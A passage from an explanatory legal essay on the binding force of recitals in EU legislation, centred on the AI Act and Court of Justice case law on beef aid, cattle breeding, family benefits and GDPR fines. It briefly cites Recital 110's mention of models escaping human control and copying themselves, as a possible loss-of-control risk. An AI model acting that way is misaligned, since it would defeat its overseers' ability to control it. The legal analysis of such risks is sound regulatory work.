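# The legal weight of recitals in AI safety regulation

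## What recitals are, and what it means for one to bind

A recital is a numbered paragraph at the start of a European Union act in which the legislature gives its reasons for the act. The articles that follow lay down the rules. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), opens with 180 recitals, and much of its material on AI safety appears mainly or only there. Lawyers broadly agree that a recital is not itself a rule. How far it can shape the rules in the articles is a harder question, which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has answered case by case.

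The definition of systemic risk illustrates the difficulty. The AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models (models able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks) carry systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the models, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't mention loss of control, the possibility that a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it. That appears in Recital 110, which lists dangers including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves.

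A company that wants to know whether EU law requires it to look for loss of control will find a duty in the articles and the words "issues of control" in a recital. Whether the duty covers loss of control depends on what kind of text a recital is.

### The parts of an EU act

In 1998 the three institutions that make EU legislation, the European Parliament, Council and Commission, agreed on a common drafting style. Their *Interinstitutional agreement on the quality of drafting of Community legislation* (1999) prescribes one order for every act of general application: title, preamble, enacting terms and, where needed, annexes. The institutions' *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for drafters, explains each part.

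The preamble is everything between the title and the first article. It begins with the citations, short lines that start "Having regard to" and record the act's legal basis and the main steps of its adoption. The AI Act's citations, reprinted in Smuha (2025), *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, name Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). These articles give the EU its powers over data protection and the internal market. The word "Whereas" follows the citations and introduces the recitals.

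Recital 3 of the AI Act is close to a textbook recital. It explains that some member states had begun to explore their own AI laws, and that diverging national laws could split the single market, which uniform obligations would prevent. It also explains the Act's unusual double legal basis: some provisions restrict how police forces process personal data, and those provisions need Article 16 TFEU. The recital gives the EU's reasons and authority for acting but imposes no duties.

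An act's duties come from its enacting terms, which consist of the articles and which the *Joint Practical Guide* describes as the legislative part of the act. Annexes hold technical detail. Under the 1998 agreement, the articles must refer to each annex, and an annex may not contain a right or obligation that the articles lack. Annex III of the AI Act, for instance, lists uses of AI such as screening job applicants, but Article 6 makes those uses high-risk and so subjects them to safety requirements. An annex therefore gets its legal force from an article, whereas a recital ordinarily has no article that gives it force in this way.

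Verbs usually distinguish recitals from enacting terms. Under the *Joint Practical Guide*, recitals must use non-mandatory language and must not be open to confusion with the enacting terms. In English, this means "should" in the recitals and "shall" in the articles. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025), which analyzes the Act in order to translate it into formal logic, finds that the Act expresses obligations with "shall", prohibitions with "shall not", and permissions with "may" or "is empowered to". It adds that "shall" sometimes has other uses. The verb is only a clue to whether a rule binds, since a "should" in a recital may simply repeat a "shall" from an article.

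Every EU regulation ends with the statement that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The phrase comes from Article 288 TFEU, where it distinguishes regulations from directives, which bind member states only as to the result and let them choose the means. "In its entirety" therefore concerns how much freedom national governments have, and it does not make the recitals binding rules, although read literally it would include them.

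### The duty to give reasons, and the ban on rules in recitals

EU legal acts contain recitals because Article 296 TFEU requires the institutions to state the reasons for their acts. According to the *Joint Practical Guide*, these reasons let people affected by an act find out how the institution used its powers, let parties to a dispute defend their interests, and let the Court of Justice carry out its review. The Court can annul an act whose reasons are inadequate, but the duty is not very demanding for general legislation. The guide advises drafters to set out the general philosophy of a basic act and to give specific reasons only for provisions that are important or that depart from that philosophy. Derogations (departures from what a provision requires) call for particular care.

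The 1998 agreement also requires recitals to give concise reasons for the main provisions without paraphrasing them. Recitals "shall not contain normative provisions or political exhortations", where a normative provision is one that lays down a rule. The guide further tells drafters to delete any recital that states a measure should be taken but gives no reason for it.

A similar rule applies to the articles, which must not contain wishes or political declarations. The guide illustrates this with a clause urging public authorities to set an example by buying eco-labelled products, and advises putting such a clause in a separate communication or recommendation. Under the two rules together, a mere hope about how industry will behave has no proper place anywhere in a binding act.

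Legislators regularly break these rules, and they can because the rules do not bind them. According to one of their own recitals, the 1998 guidelines are for the institutions' internal use and are "not legally binding". The institutions cited the guidelines again in the preamble to the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement* (2016) on better law-making, so they have not lapsed, but they are still not binding. The more detailed European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Joint Handbook for the Presentation and Drafting of Acts* (2023) was, according to its foreword, written by administrative staff and does not bind the political bodies that take part in making the law.

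### How rules get into recitals all the same

Jean-Claude Piris, then head of the Council's legal service, argued in a 2004 lecture that EU law is often unclear because it is negotiated. The lecture was published as Piris (2005), *The legal orders of the European Community and of the Member States*. He said drafters too often write like diplomats, recording a deal whose terms the negotiators already know, and negotiators sometimes complain that a text is too clear. Without a vague text, they may not agree on any text. Piris also cited a 2003 study by Robin Bellis for the British Foreign Office, which criticised lawmakers for putting things other than reasons into recitals, to the point where these become "almost a third kind of law-making". Neither man counted cases, so the evidence is one insider's testimony and one critic's judgment, though Piris had watched the process throughout his working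 life.

For most EU laws, the Parliament and the Council must approve the same text, which they usually negotiate in three-way talks, called trilogues, with the Commission assisting. Suppose the Parliament wants a new obligation and the Council refuses. They can drop it, keep it in an article with a softer verb, or move it to a recital. Moving it to a recital gives the Parliament something to show its voters, and the Council gives up little because the recital creates no enforceable duty. Neither side has much reason to specify how much legal weight the recital should have.

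The institutions' dislike of side documents probably adds to the pressure. In declarations attached to the 1998 agreement, the Parliament rejected explanatory statements altogether, and the Council preferred to put the content of any such statement in the act itself. Negotiators who want to record a shared understanding without writing a rule are left with the recitals.

The AI Act's general principles moved from an article to a recital during the negotiations. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, built around seven principles. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no article on them. The Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in June 2023, added an Article 4a that would have required everyone covered by the Act, whatever the risk of their system, to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, including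 human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. The negotiators reached a compromise that December, and the final Act has no such article. Instead, Recital 27 lists all seven principles, including accountability, which Article 4a had omitted. It describes them as "non-binding" and says they leave the Act's binding requirements untouched. It ends by encouraging industry, academics and others to take the principles into account in voluntary standards and practices, which is hard to distinguish from the political exhortation that the drafting rules forbid.

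How much did the Parliament lose? A duty of best efforts is a weak duty, but an authority could have asked a company what efforts it had made. For high-risk systems the change made little difference, because the Parliament's own text treated the detailed requirements for those systems as the way to honour the principles, and those requirements survived. The loss falls on everything else, such as a recommendation engine or an office assistant. For these systems the Act offers only voluntary codes of conduct, which Article 95 encourages. (The Act does now contain an Article 4a, but it is unrelated. Legislators inserted it in 2026 to let companies process sensitive personal data in order to detect bias.)

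Some rule-like recitals look more like instructions for use than proposed articles that were defeated, and legislators are still writing them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has 47 recitals. Recital 40 gives reasons for postponing certain deadlines, as a recital should. Recital 20, by contrast, is an instruction on how not to interpret Article 6 of the AI Act. Recital 12 accompanies a new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and it contains a working test of when a company's safeguards against such output are adequate.

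### The AI Act in brief

The Act had 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes when the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. The 2026 amending regulation inserted articles with letters after their numbers, added a fourteenth annex, and left the original recitals unchanged. Anyone interpreting an amended article now has two preambles to consult, and the older one may explain wording that has since changed.

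Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. It bans a short list of practices outright and regulates two types of high-risk system. The first type includes products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and safety components of those products. The second includes standalone systems that mainly threaten fundamental rights, such as tools that select job applicants or detect cheating in exams. The main duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers, who use a system under their own authority for non-private purposes, have fewer duties.

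The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model carries systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, test it adversarially, mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

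These rules do not all apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, sets out the stages. The signed text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
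| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

Under the 2024 text, the two groups of high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

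### What "binding" can mean

People who argue about whether recitals bind often mean different things by "bind". In the strictest sense, a text binds if it creates a duty, so that ignoring it is itself an infringement. The prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act bind in this way. In a second sense, a text binds if it settles what a duty created elsewhere requires, so a company that disregards it breaches the article containing that duty. In the loosest sense, a text binds if it is merely persuasive, meaning that a court or regulator should consider it but may then decide otherwise.

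Recital 39 of the 2026 amending regulation shows how much can depend on whether a recital binds. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules took effect is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. If a firm sells its first exam-monitoring device in October 2027 and 500 identical ones during 2028, the article does not settle whether the later devices are exempt. EU product law usually counts each unit separately. Recital 39 applies the test to the type and model instead, so one unit lawfully sold before the deadline is enough to exempt the rest.

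Recital 39 creates no duty here, and the firm does not need it to, because the exemption comes from the article. The firm needs the recital to fix the article's meaning. If it does, no authority can demand that the 500 devices meet the new requirements. If the recital is only persuasive, an authority could consider it, prefer the usual unit-by-unit approach, and demand that the devices comply.

Apparent contradictions about recitals often come from switching between these senses. In the explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, British officials described recitals as "not themselves substantive provisions of law" and, in the same passage, as a means of establishing the purpose of ambiguous legislation. Both statements can be true, because a recital can play a part in interpreting a duty without creating one. The second statement leaves open whether a recital can settle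 what a duty means or only help to.

### Four ways an expectation can relate to the articles

A provider usually wants to know whether it must do something specific, such as let outsiders test a model. The first step is to look for an anchor provision, the article or annex point whose wording the recital explains, and the second is to compare the two texts. There are four possible results.

| Class | What the articles contain | What the recital can do | Example |
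|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in an article | The conduct, in so many words | Give reasons for the duty | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
| Explains an open article | Wording that could cover the conduct but does not name it | Affect what the article means | Units of one model sold after the deadline (Recital 39 of the 2026 regulation) |
| Stands alone in a recital | No wording that could cover the conduct | Persuade | Recital 27's principles, for systems that are not high-risk |
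| Conflicts with an article | A contrary rule | Nothing against the article | The old starting date for high-risk rules (Recital 179) |

The last example results from the 2026 amendments. Recital 179 of the original Act gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act should apply, with exceptions only for provisions that apply earlier. Article 113 now postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The provider of a recruitment tool therefore did not have to comply with those rules in August 2026, even though the recital still has the old date. The Court of Justice has consistently held that when a recital conflicts with an article, the article prevails.

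A recital-only expectation is conduct that a recital says should happen but that no article explicitly requires. It may explain a broadly worded article or stand alone, and this can depend on whom it applies to. For example, human oversight is one of Recital 27's principles, but Article 14 also requires it of providers of high-risk systems, so the recital adds little for them. No article requires it of a spam filter's maker, whom the recital only encourages to provide it.

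Most disagreements will be over whether an article is broad enough to cover what the recital describes. The AI Act is full of broad words like "appropriate", "adequate" and "reasonably foreseeable". A regulator will tend to read them as imposing a duty that the recital merely spells out, while a provider's lawyers will conclude that because the article does not mention the conduct, the expectation rests on the recital alone. Loss of control is open to this dispute because the definition of systemic risk covers harm to "safety" and to "society as a whole" but does not name the ways a model might cause it.

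## Why a recital cannot create or override a rule

Since 1998, the Court of Justice has repeatedly stated that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot be used to derogate from the act's articles or to interpret them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. A provider can rely on this case law to resist an expectation found only in a recital. The cases concern matters such as beef storage, cattle breeding and cheese exports. Most reached the Court as requests for a preliminary ruling, in which a national court asks what EU law means, or whether it is valid, and then decides the dispute itself.

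Under the formula, a recital cannot create a rule, justify a derogation, or support a reading that clearly contradicts an article. Each prohibition rules out a different argument.

### A recital cannot create a rule

In the 1970s the European Community paid traders to keep beef in private storage. A general regulation of 1968 limited the aid to meat from animals slaughtered no more than six days earlier. Three later regulations, each for a temporary aid programme, extended the limit to ten days. A fourth, in 1976, had no article on the time limit. Its German version had a recital, worded like those in the three earlier regulations, stating that it was appropriate to adapt certain conditions, including the time between slaughter and storage. Casa, a German meat dealer, stored some beef more than six days after slaughter, and the German agency demanded the aid back.

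A German court of first instance sided with Casa on this point, but the Court of Justice of the European Communities disagreed in *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989). It accepted that a recital may help to interpret a rule but held that a recital "cannot in itself constitute such a rule", so the six-day limit applied. The Court added that no other language version contained the recital, so Casa was relying on an unusually weak one.

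In *Puppinck* (C-418/18 P, 2019), the Court held that a recital could not add a procedural duty that the matching article did not contain. The organisers of a European citizens' initiative, a petition with at least a million signatures that invites the Commission to propose legislation, wanted the EU to stop funding activities that destroy human embryos. The Commission declined. A recital in the regulation on these initiatives stated that the Commission should set out its legal and political conclusions separately, but the article required only that it set out those conclusions.

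No article supported Casa's recital, while the organisers' recital had an article on the same subject whose wording was one word short of supporting it. The second situation is more common in the AI Act, because many of its recitals elaborate on a duty that an article states in fewer words.

### A recital cannot justify a derogation

Swedish prosecutors charged three people over the insemination of four cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls. The breed carries a gene for excessive muscle growth, and its calves often need Caesarean delivery. Swedish law prohibited breeding liable to make animals suffer. But an EU directive barred member states from restricting the use of semen from pure-bred bulls that another member state had accepted on the basis of prescribed tests, and Belgium had accepted these bulls.

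In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), a Swedish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Communities whether a directive's preamble allowed an exception to its rules. The fourth recital seemed to support one, since it stated that any impairment of the pedigree "must be avoided" and that breeding bulls "must possess all guarantees" of their genetic value and freedom from hereditary defects. The Court held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot be a ground for derogating from the act, even though this recital used the word "must". Later judgments repeat that holding. The judges also saw no contradiction between the recital and the directive's system of tests, because the tests were the directive's own way of protecting the pedigree.

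A more recent case involved a recital that would have taken away a right. A 2011 directive entitles non-EU workers with a single permit for residence and work to the same social security treatment as nationals. France paid them family benefits for children born abroad only if they proved that the children had entered France lawfully. TX, an Armenian with the right to work in France, claimed for three children, two of whom had entered unlawfully.

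Recital 24 of the directive supported the French position, stating that the directive should grant rights only in relation to family members who came through family reunification or already resided legally in the country. In *Caisse d'allocations familiales des Hauts-de-Seine v TX* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that no article repeated this limit. Article 12 set out a general right to equal treatment and an exhaustive list of exceptions that member states could adopt, and a requirement that the children had entered lawfully was not among them. The French rule therefore breached the directive. The Court had disregarded the same recital in an Italian case in 2020, and in 2022 the Commission proposed deleting the recital's last two sentences to reflect that ruling.

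Recital 24 had a plain meaning and came from the same legislature as Article 12, but even a clear recital cannot take the place of an article.

### A recital cannot support a reading clearly contrary to the wording

In January 1990 the company Deutsches Milch-Kontor exported cheese to Yugoslavia, declared it as Gouda and received an export refund, a subsidy that covered the gap between European and world prices. Five years later the customs office demanded the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. The German Federal Finance Court noticed that, according to a recital in the regulation that fixed the refunds, the level of refund for cheese "is calculated for products intended for direct consumption". This raised the possibility that cheese for processing did not qualify.

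In a single paragraph of *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a recital cannot justify derogating from a provision or interpreting it in a way clearly contrary to its wording, citing *Nilsson* and *Manfredi* (both 1998). Cheese for processing could receive a refund if its type and composition matched one of the listed product codes, and the national court had to check whether they did.

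The judges did not explain which words the recital would have contradicted. The Commission had offered a reading that avoided the conflict. The rest of the recital dealt with rinds and waste and ruled out refunds for cheese worth less than 140 ecus (the currency unit before the euro) per 100 kilograms. The Commission took that price to be the real limit, so a refund for more valuable cheese made sense whatever the buyer did with it. The Court could have adopted this reading, but its formula let it set the recital aside without deciding what the recital meant.

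*Karen Millen* (C-345/13, 2014) is a clearer illustration. The Irish retailer Dunnes had ordered copies of a striped shirt and a knitted top for which the fashion company Karen Millen claimed EU design protection. Protection depended on "individual character", which meant that the design had to make a different overall impression from any earlier design available to the public. Dunnes wanted to compare the garments with a mixture of features from several earlier designs. A recital seemed to support this, because it called for comparison with the "existing design corpus", which suggests the whole stock of earlier designs at once. The Court held that the article required a comparison with each earlier design individually, and that the recital could not change this.

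### A test in three steps

Anyone who wants to rely on a recital can check the argument against the three prohibitions in turn.

1. **Look for the anchor provision.** If no article or annex point has wording that could carry the expectation, the recital creates neither a duty nor a right.
2. **Check for a derogation.** If the recital would permit what an article forbids, or take away what an article grants, the article prevails.
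3. **Substitute the recital's meaning into the article.** If the article's words clearly cannot bear that meaning, the reading fails.

A recital that passes all three steps can influence what the article means. The test does not settle how strong that influence is.

An Italian dispute about electricity prices involved all three steps. Energy prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the EU capped the revenues of certain electricity producers at 180 euros per megawatt-hour. Article 8 of the emergency regulation allowed member states to set a lower cap, provided that, among other conditions, they did not jeopardise investment signals and ensured that producers could cover their costs. Italy used a reference price of 56 to 58 euros in most of the country, based on average prices from 2010 to 2020, adjusted for inflation. Secab, a cooperative that runs small hydroelectric plants,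 challenged the bills it received.

The Italian court cited recitals from two EU acts, and those of the emergency regulation were quite specific. Under Recital 28, the cap should not be lower than the average peak-hour price that market participants could reasonably have expected before the war. Under Recital 39, member states should be able to let producers keep 10% of revenues above the cap, which the court treated as a guarantee for producers.

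Rantos (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos delivered on 6 February 2025*, proposed a solution to the case, which the judges could follow or reject. He stated all three prohibitions together. No one can rely on a preamble "alone" to establish rights or obligations where the body of the act has no equivalent or complementary provision, use it to derogate from the act, or use it to read the act in a way manifestly contrary to its wording.

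Rantos then applied this to each act. The Italian court had cited only recitals from a 2018 directive on renewable energy, and no article that gave effect to them, so that argument failed at the first step. The emergency regulation did have an anchor provision, Article 8, but Rantos concluded that its recitals could not impose a method of calculation that the article did not contain. Recitals 28 and 29 mainly explained why the legislature had chosen 180 euros, though they could still offer member states useful guidance. Recital 39 would not have helped Secab even if it had been binding, because its wording gives member states an option but does not give producers a right.

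The Court ruled for Italy on 22 January 2026. According to MLex's *EU law allows Italian cap on renewable power revenues, top court finds* (2026), the Court held that member states may set such caps without guaranteeing that producers keep any of the excess, as long as the caps do not harm investment in renewable energy. That condition follows the article and does not include the recital's 10%.

The word "alone" in Rantos's version rules out a duty based only on a recital, but leaves room for one based on a recital and an article together. Recital 27 of the AI Act encourages the maker of a spam filter, but that encouragement stands by itself and so creates no duty. Recital 39 of the 2026 amending regulation, on exam-monitoring devices sold after the deadline, can be read together with Article 111(2), where "system" can mean a type of product as easily as a single unit. An authority that wanted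 to resist the broader meaning would probably point out that the Court reads exceptions strictly, as it did in TX's case. That favours the narrower meaning, but does not make the broader one clearly contrary to the wording.

### Much depends on whether the article seems clear

Two of the three steps require interpreting the article before assessing the recital. Whether an anchor provision exists depends on how broadly the article's words can be read, and a reading can only be "clearly contrary" to words whose meaning is already clear. A judge who finds the article clear can dismiss the recital briefly, while one who finds it vague can legitimately use the recital to interpret it.

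In a judgment of January 2026, the Court treated the word "plausibility" in a directive as open to interpretation. The Commission had fined the hotel chain Meliá for treating customers differently according to their nationality or country of residence. A consumer association, Ius Omnibus, wanted documents from Meliá to prepare a damages claim in Portugal. The directive allows such access if the claimant shows the plausibility of the claim using reasonably available evidence. The Court had to decide whether this meant that the claim must be more likely than not to succeed.

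According to a monthly case-law digest from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), a claimant need only convince the national court that it is "reasonably acceptable" to assume the conditions for liability are met. The judges started from the usual meaning of the word at issue, which did not require a high degree of probability, and used four recitals to confirm that reading. Recital 16, read with the article, showed that the legislature did not want to place an excessive burden of proof on claimants who lack access to the evidence. The ordinary meaning and the directive's aims supported the same conclusion, so the case does not show that the recitals could have produced it alone.

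The recitals counted for Ius Omnibus because the directive on damages claims used a vague word, which a recital can explain. The French authorities could not rely on a recital in the same way, because Article 12 of the directive on single permits did not mention the children's lawful entry. The Court treated that omission as deliberate rather than as a gap for Recital 24 to fill, since the legislature had listed the permitted exceptions and left this one out.

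Vagueness and silence can be hard to tell apart. A duty to take "appropriate" measures is vague about which measures are required, but one could equally call it silent about any particular measure, such as testing by outsiders. The labels matter less than whether the article has a general term that could cover the conduct, and whether the surrounding text, such as an exhaustive list, suggests that the legislature meant to exclude it.

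### Does the Court apply its own formula consistently?

Judges could be accused of invoking the formula when a recital is inconvenient and ignoring it when a recital helps. The *TX* judgment gives this accusation some support. The Court first cited Recital 26 of the directive for the proposition that EU law leaves member states free to organise their own social security schemes. It then dismissed Recital 24, but went on to use Recital 21 to identify the purpose of requiring the worker to reside lawfully.

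Rantos concluded in his opinion that the recitals of the emergency regulation could not add obligations to Article 8. A few paragraphs later, he described the article as requiring national caps that leave investors "a reasonable margin" above the price they could have expected. The text of Article 8 that he quotes does not mention a margin, but Recitals 28 and 29 do. He may have meant only that a cap without a margin would jeopardise investment signals, which the article forbids. Even so, the recitals supplied part of the content of a binding condition, which fits awkwardly with his earlier conclusion.

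The best reply is that the formula never excluded recitals from interpretation. In 1989 the *Casa* judgment held that a recital can help explain a rule but cannot itself be one. On this view the *TX* judgment is consistent, because the Court treated each recital according to what the articles contain, regardless of which side the recital favoured. Recital 21 explains a residence requirement that Article 12 contains, and Recital 26 reflects settled case law, but Recital 24 would have added a condition that had no counterpart in the articles.

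Klimas and Vaiciukaite (2008) gave an influential account along these lines in *The Law of Recitals In European Community Legislation*. They argued that recitals have no independent legal value but can broaden the scope of an ambiguous provision, and that recitals cannot restrict the scope of an unambiguous one. This account depends on whether a provision is ambiguous, so it faces the same difficulty about clarity.

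The reply answers the charge of contradiction better than the charge of unpredictability. Courts often declare a provision clear without showing why, as in the paragraph on the cheese recital in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*. In several leading cases, the formula was also not the only reason for the result. The recital in *Casa* appeared in only one language, the judges in *Nilsson* found no conflict between recital and article, and the directive in *TX* had an exhaustive list of exceptions. These judgments are strong authority that an article prevails over a recital when the two directly conflict. They give much less guidance on closer cases, where lawyers on either side can reasonably argue about whether a conflict exists.

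### Defective reasons can bring down an act

Recitals do have one legal effect that does not depend on the meaning of any article. A breach of the duty to give reasons infringes an essential procedural requirement, and Article 263 TFEU allows the Court to annul an act on that ground. Contradictory reasons can be as serious a defect as missing ones. In *Elf Aquitaine* (C-521/09 P, 2011), a competition case, the Court held that a statement of reasons must be logical and free of inconsistencies that prevent a reader from understanding it.

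For legislation, the Court sets a low standard. *Argumentative patterns in the European Union's directives* (Andone and Coman-Kund, 2017) says a preamble should justify the EU's legal power to act, the need for action at EU level, and the proportionality of the measure. It examines internal market directives, focusing on the 2011 directive on consumer rights. Recital 65 of that directive simply asserts that member states could not sufficiently achieve its aim and that it goes no further than necessary, which the paper calls an evasion of the burden of proof. The paper analyses only one directive in detail and gives no counts, so it does not show how often the reasons are this thin.

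Two judgments suggest that the Court of Justice is fairly tolerant of gaps in the reasons a preamble gives. In *United Kingdom v Council* (C-84/94, 1996), on the working time directive, it held that a measure which clearly discloses its essential objective need not give specific reasons for each technical choice. The preamble only had to show that the legislature considered harmonisation necessary. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-460/05, 2007), the preamble gave no reasons for special provisions on holders of Polish diplomas. The Court excused the omission partly because the directive codified earlier law, and partly because Poland had helped to adopt the directive and so knew the reasons.

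The second excuse is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the duty. Reasons are supposed to inform the people an act affects as well as the governments that negotiated it, and Polish diploma holders took no part in the Council's negotiations. The lenient approach reflects the broad discretion that the Court grants the legislature over policy choices. If judges required the preamble to defend every choice in full, they would soon be reviewing the choices themselves.

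Successful challenges to legislation tend to involve a more serious defect than inadequate reasons. In *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98, 2000), the Court annulled a directive because the treaty article the legislature had relied on did not give it the power to adopt the measure. Recitals are evidence in such disputes because the legislature uses them to explain why it has the power to act. Recital 3 of the AI Act, on diverging national laws and the single market, gives such an explanation.

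A company that objected to the AI Act's reasons would have little chance under this standard, and it would also face procedural obstacles. Article 263 gives challengers two months, which ran out in 2024, and it rarely lets private companies challenge legislation directly. A company could still argue before a national court that a provision is invalid and ask that court to refer the question to the Court of Justice. If the argument succeeded, the Court would declare the provision invalid because the reasons given for it were inadequate. It would not replace the provision with the recital, so such a challenge could remove a duty from the Act but not add one.

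## How a recital settles the meaning of an unclear rule

When an article is unclear, the Court of Justice can adopt the meaning that a recital suggests, and the article then binds with that meaning. The recital itself still creates no duty. How much a recital contributes varies. In one data protection case the Court took nearly its whole answer from a recital, while in another it had its answer before it turned to the recital.

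### Where recitals enter the Court's method

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets a provision by considering its wording, objectives and context, including EU law as a whole. The provision's origins may also help. The CJEU stated this approach in *Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände — Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (*Planet49*, 2019), a judgment on website cookies.

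Recitals are not a separate part of the formula, but the Court uses them in every part of it. It most often uses them to identify an act's objectives, because legislators give their reasons there. Recitals also form part of the context of each article, and in *Planet49* the Court even cited one while discussing the wording. The CJEU's *Friederike Wallentin-Hermann v Alitalia* (2008), on a cancelled flight, gives a more explicit rule for terms that EU law leaves undefined. Judges start from the usual meaning in everyday language, take account of context and purpose, and may use the preamble to explain the act's content.

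According to the explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, clear wording usually settles a rule's meaning without the need for recitals. But the Court often cites recitals to confirm a reading it already considers clear. A citation alone therefore doesn't show that a recital affected the result. That depends on whether the Court's other arguments would have been enough without it.

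The Court usually has many of those other arguments to draw on. In *The Court of Justice of the E.U*, Petrić (2023) analyzed how it answered 135 questions of interpretation from national courts. It relied on the provision's wording for 76 of them, consistency with other provisions for 111, and its own earlier judgments for 112. Petrić also found that when the Court calls wording clear, it has often reached that view by comparing the provision with neighbouring ones. His sample covers only references in which the national court had proposed an answer, about a seventh of those the Court received in the period. But it consists mostly of routine disputes, which are a better guide to ordinary practice than famous cases. In such disputes, a recital usually has to fit with the surrounding articles and the case law.

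Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't define accuracy. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) have no case law to draw on yet. They interpret the duty from its wording, context and purpose, using the relevant recitals alongside the surrounding provisions. They call Recital 97 legally non-binding but still use it to explain how an AI model differs from an AI system. Their main conclusion, that providers must report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, rests on Articles 11 and 13 and an annex.

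### A ceiling for fines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, contains a clear example of a recital settling an open term. Article 83 limits fines for the most serious breaches to 20 million euros or, "in the case of an undertaking", 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No article defines "undertaking", which could mean either the company that broke the law or its whole corporate group.

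Under Recital 150, "undertaking" should have the same meaning when authorities impose fines as it has in Articles 101 and 102 TFEU, the treaty's competition rules. Under the case law on those rules, an undertaking is an economic unit, even if it legally consists of several companies.

The Berlin data protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a property company, about 14.4 million euros for failing to arrange for the regular deletion of tenants' data that it no longer needed. In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU held that authorities must use the competition-law concept of an undertaking when they calculate a fine under Article 83 of the GDPR, "read in the light of recital 150". It added that only a fine based on the recipient's real economic capacity can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, as Article 83(1) requires.

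That requirement supports the broad meaning, but the reference to competition law comes from the recital, so the recital largely settled this point. It may even have overridden a definition. Article 4(18) of the GDPR defines an "enterprise" as a natural or legal person engaged in economic activity, which suggests a single company. The English text uses a different word in Article 83, but the French text uses *entreprise* in both places. A French lawyer could argue that the recital contradicts the definition and must give way. The Court quoted Article 4(18) when setting out the law but didn't mention it when explaining how to calculate fines.

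A preliminary ruling binds the court that asked for it, and other courts treat it as the authoritative meaning of the provision. A Danish case soon showed this in practice. Prosecutors accused ILVA, a furniture chain, of breaching the GDPR in how it stored data on at least 350,000 former customers. They asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about 201,000 euros), based partly on the turnover of ILVA's parent group. The court in Aarhus fined ILVA 100,000 kroner. It found that ILVA had been merely negligent, and it disregarded the group's turnover because the prosecutors had charged only ILVA. On appeal, the prosecutors relied on Recital 150.

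In *ILVA A/S* (2025), the CJEU had little left to decide about the word "undertaking" and repeated its 2023 reasoning. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is 20 million euros or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. On the turnover figures in the case, it would be 20 million euros for ILVA alone, because 4% of its turnover is less than 10 million, and about 35 million for the group.

The Court then distinguished the ceiling from the fine itself, which was far below either figure. An authority or court must set the fine according to the gravity of the breach, the degree of fault and the other factors in Article 83(2), none of which refers to undertakings. Belonging to a group still matters because it affects the recipient's economic capacity, and therefore whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Recital 150 determined the ceiling, but the group's relevance to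 the actual fine depends at least as much on Article 83(1).

### Software that checks prescriptions

In 2014 a French government decree made certification compulsory for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, an association of medical device companies, and Philips France challenged the decree. Their case depended on whether such software was a medical device, because a device with the CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements, can circulate throughout the EU without further national certification.

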